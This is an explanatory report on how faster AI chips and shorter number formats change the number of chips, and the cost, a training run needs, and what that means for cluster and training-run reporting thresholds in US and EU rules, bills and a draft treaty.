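# How improving AI hardware changes the cluster size and cost of a training run, and what that means for cluster reporting rules

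## What a training run needs and which clusters must be reported

Cluster reporting rules require the owners of large AI computing clusters to report them to a government. A cluster is a set of specialised chips linked closely enough to work on one calculation together. Regulators worry about training runs, the long computations that produce new AI models. The rules rest on the assumption that training a dangerous model requires a large cluster, and therefore that a list of large clusters includes the places where such a model could be trained.

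President Joe Biden introduced a duty of this kind in the United States by executive order in October 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Officials, senators and researchers have drafted other such rules. Every one needs a size threshold above which a cluster's owner must report it. But chips keep getting faster and cheaper, and developers keep finding ways to train a given model with less computation. Whether a threshold remains effective depends on what it measures (operations per second, chips, megawatts or dollars) and on which part of the technology has improved.

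### Training, chips and clusters

A modern AI model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, software feeds the network a batch of examples, measures how far its output is from the correct one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many thousands of times, with a new batch each time. Developers call the first long pass through a huge dataset pre-training and everything after it post-training. Post-training can include fine-tuning on a narrower set of examples, or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software adjusts the parameters according to how well it scores.

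Almost all of this work is multiplying and adding. Each arithmetic step on numbers with a fractional part is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a run's size is usually measured by its total FLOP. A common rule of thumb for language models is about six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or a piece of one) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, a six followed by 24 zeros. Some well-known models of 2025 are close to that size. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI.

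Speed is measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). FLOP/s relates to FLOP as kilometres per hour relate to kilometres. Legal texts often use OP/s instead, which also counts arithmetic on whole numbers.

AI chips are processors built for matrix arithmetic, which makes up most of the computation in a training run. The best known are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and Google's TPUs. Their speed is usually compared with that of Nvidia's H100, which peaks at 989 trillion operations per second (989 TFLOP/s, or 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s). One H100-equivalent is that much computing speed on any hardware.

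The 989 figure is for FP16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits. Chips do more operations per second in shorter formats, and an H100 is about twice as fast at 8 bits. To compare chips across formats, regulators multiply peak speed by the number of bits and call the product total processing performance, or TPP. An H100's TPP at 16 bits is 989 × 16 = 15,824. Its TPP at 8 bits is about the same, because the speed roughly doubles when the number of bits is halved.

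A chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, mounted beside the processor, to hold the model and its training state. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of it. To work together as a cluster, chips also need a fast interconnect, the set of links that carry data between them within a server, a rack or a whole data centre. Engineers measure its capacity in gigabits per second (Gbit/s).

No cluster runs at its theoretical peak speed for long. Chips wait for data from memory and for one another, and they stop when a part fails. A training run's utilisation is the share of the cluster's peak speed that it achieves.

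### The equation

Four quantities fix the size of a run:

C = N × P × U × T

Here C is the total FLOP, N the number of chips, P the peak speed of each chip in FLOP/s, U the utilisation and T the length of the run in seconds. Take 1,000 H100s that work for 30 days (2.59 million seconds) at 40% utilisation:

1,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 2.59 × 10^6 ≈ 10^24 FLOP

The 40% is an assumption for this example. Scher and colleagues assume 50% in their cost estimates, which would bring the total to about 1.3 × 10^24.

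A threshold in operations per second (OP/s) applies to the peak speed of the whole cluster, N × P. Rearranging the equation gives N × P = C / (U × T), so the peak speed a run needs does not depend on the speed of each chip. A developer who buys chips twice as fast needs half as many, but the cluster that finishes the run in 30 days has the same total speed and stays on the same side of the threshold. With a threshold of 800 chips, the faster hardware would take this run from above the threshold to below it, because the cluster would shrink from 1,000 chips to 500.

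A developer can reduce the N × P it needs by training for longer, since doubling T halves the required N × P. It can also use a better training method that reaches the same capability with a smaller C. Researchers call this algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little training compute it takes to reach a given capability. Price-performance is the peak operations per second that a dollar of hardware buys. Improving it lowers the cost of a cluster of a given speed but doesn't change the speed a training run needs.

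### Why regulators want two kinds of threshold

A run threshold is a legal threshold for C, the total FLOP of one training run. A cluster threshold is a legal threshold for the size of a cluster, usually N × P together with some condition on the interconnect.

The run threshold is closer to what regulators care about, because a model's abilities depend in large part on the computation used to train it. But only the developer knows C for certain. An outsider has to trust the developer's figure or inspect the logs, and can inspect only a plan before the run starts.

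A cluster has to be built before a training run can start, and outsiders can see it. Somebody has to order the chips, find a building and contract for electricity. The cluster then stays in one place for years and may host many runs. Scher and colleagues base their verification scheme on this visibility. Their methods for finding chips include supply-chain tracking, mandatory reports, power-consumption monitoring and on-site inspections. They argue that such a search is practical because frontier development takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips.

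The two thresholds also apply to different parties. Many developers rent their computing from a cloud company, so a run threshold applies to the developer and a cluster threshold to the owner of the machines. Biden's order used both when it told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreigners who used their machines to train certain large models. Until the department chose its own criteria, the rules were to cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster of 10^20 OP/s.

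Cluster size is an imperfect stand-in for dangerous runs. The owner of a huge cluster may use it only for inference, which means answering users' questions with a finished model. And a smaller cluster can complete a large run if it has long enough. At 40% utilisation, a cluster exactly at the order's threshold of 10^20 OP/s completes 10^26 operations, the threshold for a training run, in about 29 days. The two thresholds therefore match if a run lasts about a month. If a run lasts four months, a cluster a quarter of that size can do the same job, and its owner has nothing to report. The order contained no figure for the length of a run.

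### The cluster thresholds

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which appeared in the Federal Register (2023), covered anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster", individuals as well as companies. Owners had to report that the cluster existed, where it was and how much total computing power it had. Until the Secretary of Commerce defined other conditions, a cluster counted if it met all of these:

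- its machines stood together in a single data centre;
- data-centre networking of over 100 Gbit/s connected them "transitively", so that two machines counted as connected if a chain of such links joined them;
- it had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI.

It takes about 101,000 H100s to reach the order's reporting threshold of 10^20 OP/s at peak FP16 speed. But the order did not specify FP16 or any other number format, as DatacenterDynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute* pointed out. An H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit formats as in 16-bit ones, so half as many would reach the threshold if it were measured in 8 bits.

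The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that also runs US export controls, proposed a permanent version in September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). It kept the threshold of 10^20 OP/s but specified that a cluster must exceed it "for AI training, without sparsity". Sparsity lets a chip skip some multiplications by zero. Manufacturers often advertise the higher speed this makes possible, which for an H100 is double the ordinary speed, but the proposal would not count it. The proposal would also count a multiply-accumulate (one multiplication and one addition, which chips perform as a single step) as two operations. It does not specify the number format.

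BIS narrowed the definition by raising the networking condition from 100 to 300 Gbit/s. A cluster with 200 Gbit/s links met the order's test but would fail BIS's. BIS also widened the definition by dropping the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre, so machines in separate buildings can count as one cluster if the links between them are fast enough.

Each quarter, a company would have had to tell BIS about any cluster above the reporting threshold that it had acquired or planned to acquire within six months. It would have reported training runs above 10^26 operations on the same schedule. BIS would then have sent questions on topics including security measures and safety tests, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. BIS justified the rule mainly as a survey of the defence industrial base. It wanted to know which American companies were training such models,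 which planned to, and which had "the computing hardware necessary" to do so. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, all of them well-resourced technology firms, and said the threshold for training runs was higher than the compute used to train all or virtually all models then in use.

In December 2024, U.S. Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced S.5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. It defines a "covered data center" as a set of physically co-located machines with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 OP/s, "including those connected" by networking of over 100 Gbit/s for training frontier models. The word "including" makes the networking clause read more like an example than a requirement, so the bill may cover more clusters than the order did. Owners would have to report less than under the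 order. They would give the facility's location and the owner's name, and could be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to comply.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is a proposed treaty, centred on the United States and China, to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans. It defines a "covered chip cluster" as any set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing speed or memory. The limits are 15,824 TFLOP/s in FP16 (a TPP of 253,184) and 1,280 gigabytes, and a cluster that exceeds either would be allowed only in a monitored facility. Chips belong to the same cluster if they share a location, if the links between their servers total more than 25 Gbit/s, or if they work together on one task over any network. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would therefore qualify. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10^24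 FLOP.

The American threshold of 10^20 OP/s is more than 6,000 times higher than the draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. They differ because US officials wanted to know about the few largest sites in the country, while the draft is meant to ensure that no unmonitored cluster anywhere is capable of a significant run. The draft also avoids the ambiguity about formats by stating capacity in TPP as well as FP16 speed. A slightly different version of the text, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It*, has the same limit but applies it to speed without the memory test.

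### Run thresholds and what is in force

Far more of the law in force concerns training runs than clusters. The European Union's AI Act has the lowest threshold of any statute here, at 10^25 FLOP. The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than this carries systemic risk, and its developer takes on extra duties. In the United States, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all use 10^26 FLOP, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

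| Law or proposal | Run threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | In force; duties for these models since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Enacted; due to take effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations | Passed; awaiting signature in mid-2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (US House) | 10^26 operations | Proposal |
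| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Revoked January 2025 |
| Draft agreement (Scher and colleagues) | 10^22 FLOP monitored; 10^24 prohibited | Proposal |

These figures differ in what they count. The *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill by Representative Jay Obernolte (text dated July 22, 2026), adds the compute of later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original run. Scher and colleagues give post-training a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP and treat any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training. For the number of operations, they use the higher of the FP16 equivalent and the raw count in the format used.

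The proposed FRONTIER Act also sets thresholds in dollars. A "large frontier developer" has revenues above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development, both over 36 months. A further category starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. These thresholds apply to a company's whole AI effort, so the company may still meet them if the cost of one run falls.

The cluster thresholds have fared worse. Under Biden's order, BIS sent a mandatory survey in January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, the largest models. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, January 20, 2025, and confirmed this to Congress that March in a letter that Congress printed with the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). S.5616 went to the Senate's commerce committee and lapsed two weeks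 after its introduction, when that Congress ended in January 2025. No government backs the draft agreement.

The status of the BIS proposal is less clear. The revocation removed the instruction to write the rule but left in place the Defense Production Act, on which BIS had based its power to demand the reports. In September 2025, eight months after the revocation, Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) still listed the proposal on the agency's agenda under "Final Rule Stage". An agenda entry is not binding, and BIS has since turned to export controls, publishing an interim final rule on November 19, 2026 on remote access to advanced chips through data centres in third countries. Unless BIS has quietly completed the 2024 rule, none of these four cluster thresholds is binding in December 2026.

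## Faster chips and shorter number formats: how many chips a fixed run needs

Solving C = N × P × U × T for N gives the number of chips a training run needs:

N = C / (P × U × T)

A training run that needed 25,000 of Nvidia's best data-centre chips in 2020 would need about 1,900 of its best chips in 2026. A threshold in operations per second applies equally to both clusters, but only if the regulator and the developer count operations in the same number format, and developers are moving to shorter formats.

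### One run on five generations of chips

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, makes a convenient yardstick. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, estimates its training run at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The run lasted 90 to 100 days, according to Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*. Take 90 days (7.78 million seconds) and a utilisation of 35%, which is towards the low end of the 30–50% that Epoch AI considers typical of large runs. The cluster then needs a total peak speed of

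2.1 × 10^25 / (0.35 × 7.78 × 10^6) ≈ 7.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s

Dividing this by the speed of one chip gives the number of chips. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, peaks at 312 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic (*GPT-4 Predictions*), so the run would take about 24,700 of them.

| Chip | 16-bit peak (TFLOP/s) | 8-bit peak | 4-bit peak | Chips for the GPT-4 run, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | – | – | 24,700 |
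| H100 | 989 | 1,979 | – | 7,800 |
| GB200 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 3,090 |
| GB300 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 3,090 |
| Rubin | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 1,930 |

All speeds are for floating-point arithmetic without sparsity, and a dash means the chip doesn't support that format. The figures for the three newest chips come from the manufacturer's data sheets. Nvidia advertises 360,000 TFLOP/s in 16 bits for a 72-GPU GB200 rack. That figure includes a doubling from sparsity, so the speed of one GPU without sparsity is 360,000 / 72 / 2 = 2,500 TFLOP/s. For Rubin, Nvidia gives the speed of a single GPU without sparsity.

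The number of chips falls by a factor of almost 13 from the first row to the last, but the cluster's total speed is 7.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s in every row. That is about 8% of the 10^20 OP/s threshold in Biden's order, so the order would not have covered a cluster just big enough for this run, whether it used A100s or Rubins. A threshold of 10,000 chips would have covered only the A100 cluster.

A threshold based on the number of chips would also have to define "chip". Nvidia builds each Blackwell GPU (used in the GB200 and GB300) from two large pieces of silicon and counts the pair as one GPU.

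Recent speed gains have mostly been in the shorter number formats. Nvidia's GB300 is no faster than the GB200 in 16 or 8 bits, but it is 1.5 times as fast in 4 bits. Rubin is 1.6 times as fast as the GB300 in 16 bits and 3.5 times as fast in 8 bits.

Nvidia, which sells the chips, projects larger savings than 16-bit speed would suggest. For a workload it chose, training a model with 10 trillion parameters on 100 trillion tokens in a month, it projects that Rubin would need a quarter as many GPUs as the GB200. This fourfold reduction exceeds the 3.5-fold gain in 8-bit and 4-bit speed, so part of it must come from higher utilisation, which depends on memory and interconnect as well as arithmetic.

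### A check against DeepSeek-V3

According to long-standing but unconfirmed reports, GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000 A100s, which agrees with the calculation. This agreement is weak evidence for the calculation, because outside estimates of the run's size draw on the same leaks. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published the details of its V3 model, which allows a fairer test.

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, which works out to 54 days. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia modified to comply with US export rules. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), it has slower 64-bit arithmetic, which hardly matters for AI, and slower links between the chips in a server (400 gigabytes per second instead of 900). Its 16-bit peak is therefore the same as the H100's, 989 TFLOP/s.

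V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that only some of its parameters work on any one token. For V3 the number is 37 billion. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token gives

6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

With the same 35% utilisation as before, the formula predicts about 2,030 chips, within 1% of the real number.

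Such a close match is partly luck. The formula would give about 2,400 chips at 30% utilisation and about 1,400 at 50%, and an outsider wouldn't know which utilisation to assume. Such an estimate is accurate to within a few tens of per cent, which is enough to tell whether a run is above or below a threshold, unless it is close to it.

A bigger complication is that V3 did most of its arithmetic in 8 bits. Each chip averaged about 343 TFLOP/s over the run, which is 35% of its 16-bit peak but only 17% of its 8-bit peak. Using the 8-bit peak and 35% utilisation in the formula would have given about 1,000 chips, half the real number. For their cost estimates, Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation in 8 bits on newer chips, about three times what DeepSeek achieved.

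Part of the shortfall arose because DeepSeek kept several parts of the model in longer formats and set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to move data. The six-FLOP rule also leaves out some of the computation, so the true utilisation was somewhat higher than 17%. Still, the 8-bit and 4-bit peak speeds on a data sheet are a poor guide to the minimum number of chips a run needs.

DeepSeek's cluster had a peak of 2.0 × 10^18 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision and twice that at 8-bit, or 2% and 4% of the order's threshold. The company rates the finished model as comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading commercial models of 2024. The comparison with GPT-4o is stronger evidence of better algorithms than of faster chips.

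### The largest clusters keep growing

Chips across the whole market improve more slowly on average than the jump from the A100 to Rubin suggests. *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman, 2024) found that 16-bit speed per chip had risen by 36% a year. At that rate, a fixed run needs about a quarter fewer chips each year.

The biggest clusters improve faster because their owners buy the newest chips. For *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues collected data on 500 systems and fitted trends to those that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they opened, between 2019 and early 2025. Speed per chip grew by a factor of 1.6 a year (90% confidence interval 1.5 to 1.7). The number of chips per cluster also grew by a factor of 1.6 a year (1.5 to 1.8), so the leading clusters became about 2.5 times as fast each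 year.

A developer repeating the same run on the newest hardware could have bought over a third fewer chips each year, but the leading companies bought 60% more each year. In January 2019 the system with the most chips in the top ten was Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Summit, with 27,648. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000. Colossus was over 50 times as fast as Summit, and its 16-bit peak of 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s was twice the order's threshold. A GPT-4-size run over 90 days would have needed about 4% of Colossus.

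Growth has since sped up, at least at single sites. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity in one data centre has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. The estimate rests on ten data points. When Epoch varied them within their margins of error, the yearly growth factor ranged from 2.3 to 5.1.

Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2, in Tennessee, would reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, and Epoch's *Our latest work* still listed it as the world's largest AI data centre that November. Epoch measures H100-equivalents by 8-bit speed, so this is about 2.2 × 10^21 OP/s in 8 bits, or 22 times the order's threshold. A data centre in Inner Mongolia, China, that runs on Huawei chips has about 7% of that capacity.

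By the end of May 2026, about 20 of the sites in Epoch AI's table had passed 101,000 H100-equivalents, roughly the order's threshold at 16-bit precision. Some of these sites may not be single training clusters, because an owner can divide a data centre among several customers. The sites belonged to around ten companies. BIS had expected its 2024 proposal to affect no more than 15 companies at first, so the threshold would still cover only a small group of owners, although each of them now has more to report.

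Training compute for frontier language models has also risen, by about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest known run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A run of that size would take the 2025 version of Colossus about 83 days at 35% utilisation. The first model above 10^26 FLOP was Grok 3, in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. However, Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI put its effort into post-training.

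The largest training run usually uses only part of the largest cluster. Pilz and colleagues found that between 2019 and 2025 the biggest company clusters consistently had about ten times the speed that the biggest runs needed. Companies use the rest for experiments, smaller models and serving customers. A reporting threshold set just below the size of the world's largest cluster would therefore miss most clusters that can do a record-breaking run. By Lee's figures, Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta data centre alone could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's each month in December 2025.

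Electricity use has grown more slowly than computing. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity at one site has doubled every ten months, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. The two records can belong to different sites. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, first in November 2026 with 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 is second with 946 megawatts, though it has more computing capacity. Pilz and colleagues measured the underlying improvement in efficiency at 1.34 times as many operations per watt each year, which cuts the power needed for a fixed run by about a quarter annually.

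A reporting threshold set in megawatts would therefore miss increasingly powerful clusters. Colossus drew about 300 megawatts in March 2025, or 150 megawatts for each 10^20 FLOP/s of 16-bit speed. Nvidia says that a 100-megawatt site can hold 40,000 Rubin chips, with a combined speed of 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 63 megawatts for each 10^20 FLOP/s.

If the trends up to 2025 continue, Pilz and colleagues expect the leading system of June 2030 to have two million chips, draw 9 gigawatts and reach 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, 200 times the order's threshold. They think electricity is the most likely obstacle.

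### Why shorter formats are faster and less accurate

A chip stores a fractional number in three parts. One bit holds the sign, the exponent bits set the scale, as the power of ten does in scientific notation, and the mantissa bits hold the digits. More exponent bits give a wider range, and more mantissa bits put neighbouring numbers closer together. BF16, the usual 16-bit format for training, has eight exponent bits and seven mantissa bits. A common 8-bit format has four and three. The 4-bit format on Nvidia's newest chips has two and one, so it can represent only 15 different values: zero and, with either sign, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6.

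Halving the number of bits in each number speeds up a chip for two reasons. First, a multiplier works like long multiplication on paper, multiplying every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so a circuit for half as many digits needs well under half the space and at least two can fit in place of one. Second, the wires and memory carry a fixed number of bits per second, so they can deliver twice as many numbers when each is half as long. On the H100 and GB200, each halving exactly doubles peak speed.

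That ratio is a design choice, though. Rubin is 4.4 times as fast in 8 bits as in 16 because Nvidia gave more of the chip to short formats. Each generation has also added new short formats, including 8-bit floating point with the H100 and Nvidia's own 4-bit format, NVFP4, with Blackwell.

Shorter formats reduce accuracy. Training changes each parameter in tiny steps, and a coarse format can round them away. In the 8-bit format above, the next number after 1 is 1.125. If a parameter equals 1 and the training software tries to add 0.001, the result rounds back to 1, so the model learns nothing from that step, however often it is repeated.

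Errors also build up when a chip computes long sums, and every entry in a matrix product is a sum of thousands of products. DeepSeek found that the H800's 8-bit circuits kept only about 14 bits of precision in the running total. In a test with 4,096 products per sum, the largest error was nearly 2%.

Short formats also cover a limited range. A number above the largest value the format can hold is cut down to that value, and one that is too small becomes zero. Engineers deal with this by scaling. Before converting a group of numbers, the software divides them all by a common factor, chosen so that the largest just fits, and it multiplies by that factor afterwards. If a group contains 3 and 2, dividing by 0.5 gives 6 and 4, which the 4-bit format can store exactly. Adding an outlier of 60 to the group raises the factor to 10, so the 2 becomes 0.2, which rounds to zero.

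Using smaller groups helps because each outlier then affects fewer other numbers. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes using one scaling factor for each group of 128 activations (the intermediate results that pass between layers) and one for each 128-by-128 block of parameters. NVFP4 uses even smaller groups, with one 8-bit factor for every 16 numbers and a second factor for the whole matrix. These factors raise storage from 4 to about 4.5 bits per number.

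Developers also keep the calculations most sensitive to rounding in longer formats, a practice called mixed precision. DeepSeek did the large matrix multiplications in 8 bits but kept the first and last stages of the model, and the attention calculations that relate tokens to one another, in 16 or 32 bits. It stored a master copy of the parameters in 32 bits so that small updates were not lost, and it moved the running totals into 32-bit storage after every 128 products.

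Training with four-bit numbers needs further methods, and Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes two. The first is stochastic rounding. Ordinary rounding always turns 2.4 into 2, and over millions of steps the error adds up in one direction. Stochastic rounding turns 2.4 into 2 with a 60% chance and into 3 with a 40% chance, so the results average 2.4. The second is a Hadamard transform, which mixes the numbers in a group so that an outlier spreads across all of them. The software applies it to both matrices before multiplying them, and the two transforms cancel out in the product.

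### How well 8-bit and 4-bit training works

Researchers usually test a short format by training the same model twice, once in that format and once in a longer one, and comparing the loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

| Experiment | Format | Model | Training tokens | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report | 8-bit | Two test models, similar to DeepSeek-V2-Lite and DeepSeek-V2 | About 1 trillion | Under 0.25% against 16-bit |
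| Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4 | 4-bit | 12 billion parameters | 10 trillion | Under 1% for most of the run, just over 1.5% at the end, against 8-bit |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 4-bit | 8 billion parameters | 1 trillion | Under 1.2% against 16-bit |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 4-bit | 30 billion parameters, 3 billion active per token | 1 trillion | Under 0.81% against 16-bit |

The case for 8-bit training is strong. DeepSeek considers its 0.25% gap to be within the random variation between runs, and it then trained V3 itself in 8 bits without a serious failure. The gap was measured only on test models, because DeepSeek didn't train a second V3 in 16 bits for comparison.

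The results for 4-bit training are good but less settled. A 12-billion-parameter model that Nvidia trained in 4 bits scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62% for the same model trained in 8 bits. The 4-bit model did better on some mathematics tests but worse on coding, averaging 56.7% against 59.5%. Nvidia suspects the coding results are noisy. It also found that switching to 16 bits for the last part of training removes most of the gap in loss.

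None of these models trained entirely in 4 bits. Nvidia kept 16% of the main layers in 16-bit arithmetic, because training broke down when it converted them all. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues hoped that better methods might make this unnecessary. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026), they combined the most promising earlier techniques into one recipe, which cut the gap in loss by 0.24 percentage points on the smaller model and 0.36 on the larger. But when they put every layer of the 8-billion-parameter model in 4 bits, training still failed after about 300 billion tokens.

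They also found that short tests are misleading, because the ranking of the methods didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens and some weaker ones looked better at first. This matters for extrapolating to frontier models, because the public 4-bit runs have been much smaller. Nvidia called its 10-trillion-token run the longest publicly documented in 4 bits when it published in September 2025. By the six-FLOP rule, that run used 7 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the 10^26 at which American run thresholds start. Most of the evidence also comes from Nvidia, which sells the chips and employs several of Agrusa's co-authors.

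Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so closing even a small gap in loss takes significant extra compute. Early studies of language models suggested that doubling the compute lowers loss by roughly 3.4%. On that basis, closing a gap of 1.5% would take about a third more compute. Four-bit arithmetic is two or three times as fast as 8-bit on the Blackwell chips, so training in 4-bit can still be worthwhile despite the extra compute.

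The layers that stay in 16 bits reduce the gain, however. If they account for 16% of the arithmetic and a Rubin does the rest in 4 bits, the 16-bit work takes more than half of the time, because the chip does it at only 4,000 TFLOP/s, compared with 35,000 for the 4-bit work. The combined speed is about 15,600 TFLOP/s, slower than doing everything in 8 bits. Running those layers in 8 bits instead, an option Nvidia also recommends, would raise the speed to about 30,000 TFLOP/s. At that speed and 35% utilisation, the GPT-4 run would need about 260 Rubins, compared with 440 if everything ran in 8 bits and 1,930 if everything ran in 16. DeepSeek's experience suggests that the real savings would be smaller.

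### What the format does to a threshold

The table below shows how many chips it takes to reach 10^20 OP/s in each number format. Neither Biden's order nor the BIS proposal specified which format to use. The last column uses TPP, which is speed multiplied by bit width.

| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | At a TPP of 1.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 320,500 | – | – | 320,500 |
| H100 | 101,100 | 50,500 | – | 101,100 |
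| GB200 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| GB300 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 6,700 | 26,700 |
| Rubin | 25,000 | 5,700 | 2,900 | 11,400 |

The choice of number format changes the number of chips needed by a factor of two for the H100 and almost nine for Rubin. About 2,900 Rubins fill 40 racks and would draw about 7 megawatts, by Nvidia's figures. An official who set a threshold of 10^20 operations per second with A100s and 16-bit arithmetic in mind was thinking of more than 300,000 chips.

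When BIS proposed the rule in September 2024, the largest AI data centre on Epoch AI's list was Colossus, with about 100,000 H100-equivalents. That is 9.9 × 10^19 OP/s in 16 bits, just under the threshold, and about 2 × 10^20 OP/s in 8 bits, above it. Whether Colossus had to be reported would therefore have depended on the number format, which the proposed rule did not specify.

A large OpenAI run raises the same problem. In its work on OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimates that the run used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 35% utilisation, that is between 1.1 × 10^26 and 4.9 × 10^26 FLOP, so even the low end is above the order's threshold for a run. Yet even 100,000 H100s fall just short of the cluster threshold when measured at 16-bit speed, although more than 50,500 would exceed it at 8-bit speed.

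The BIS proposal specifies chip speed "without sparsity". Sparsity lets Nvidia's chips skip half of the multiplications if at least two of every four neighbouring parameters are zero. Developers can sometimes arrange this in a finished model, but ordinary training must be able to change every parameter, so it gets no benefit. Using the advertised speed with sparsity would reduce the 16-bit figure for the H100 from 101,100 chips to about 50,500. By coincidence, that is also the 8-bit figure without sparsity, so the two are easy to confuse on a data sheet.

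The rule that a multiply-accumulate counts as two operations has a similar purpose. Data sheets already count this way. An owner who counted it as one would report half the speed and could have twice as many chips before reaching the threshold.

TPP removes most of the ambiguity about formats. A threshold of 10^20 OP/s in 16 bits becomes a TPP of 1.6 billion. A GB200 has a TPP of 40,000 in 16, 8 or 4 bits, so 40,000 GB200s reach the threshold in any of these formats.

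TPP works less well for chips that favour short formats. Rubin's TPP is 64,000 in 16 bits but 140,000 in 8 or 4 bits, so a rule based on TPP still has to specify which value counts. The table uses the highest. The choice also affects the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which limits unmonitored clusters to a TPP of 253,184. Exceeding that limit takes two Rubins at their 8-bit TPP or four at their 16-bit TPP.

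A law that named a single number format would be simple, but it could mismeasure new hardware because manufacturers drop formats as well as add them. Between the GB200 and the GB300, Nvidia cut the 8-bit integer speed of a rack from 720,000 to 24,000 trillion operations per second. Under a rule that measured only 8-bit integer arithmetic, the newer rack would have counted as 30 times slower.

TPP also has a drawback. It gives a 4-bit operation a quarter of the weight of a 16-bit one, although a training run needs about the same number of operations in either format. A developer who moves from 16 bits to 4 can therefore do the same run on a cluster with a quarter of the TPP. A threshold in 16-bit operations per second has the same problem, and the problem is worse for chips such as Rubin. Shorter formats can thus bring a run below either kind of threshold, which faster chips alone don't do.

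At 40% utilisation, a cluster exactly at the order's threshold needs 29 days for 10^26 operations if it trains in the number format the law counts. If the law counts 16-bit speed and the developer trains in 4 bits, 25,000 Rubins meet the threshold and could finish in little more than three days. If the threshold is instead a TPP of 1.6 billion, 11,400 Rubins meet it and could finish in about a week. Both of these shorter times assume that every layer runs in 4 bits and that utilisation doesn't fall, and the experiments so far support neither assumption. At V3's 17% of peak, the cluster that meets the TPP threshold would take 17 days, still well under 29 days.

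## What a dollar of hardware buys and what a run costs

At the end of 2025, a dollar spent on AI chips bought about 2.5 times as much computing speed as at the start of 2023. Cheaper chips let more buyers afford a cluster fast enough for a given run, although the total speed the run needs stays the same. They also allow a faster cluster to stay under any threshold set in dollars. But rental prices rose in 2026, so a developer renting chips late in the year paid more for the same run than a year earlier.

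### Why estimates of price-performance differ

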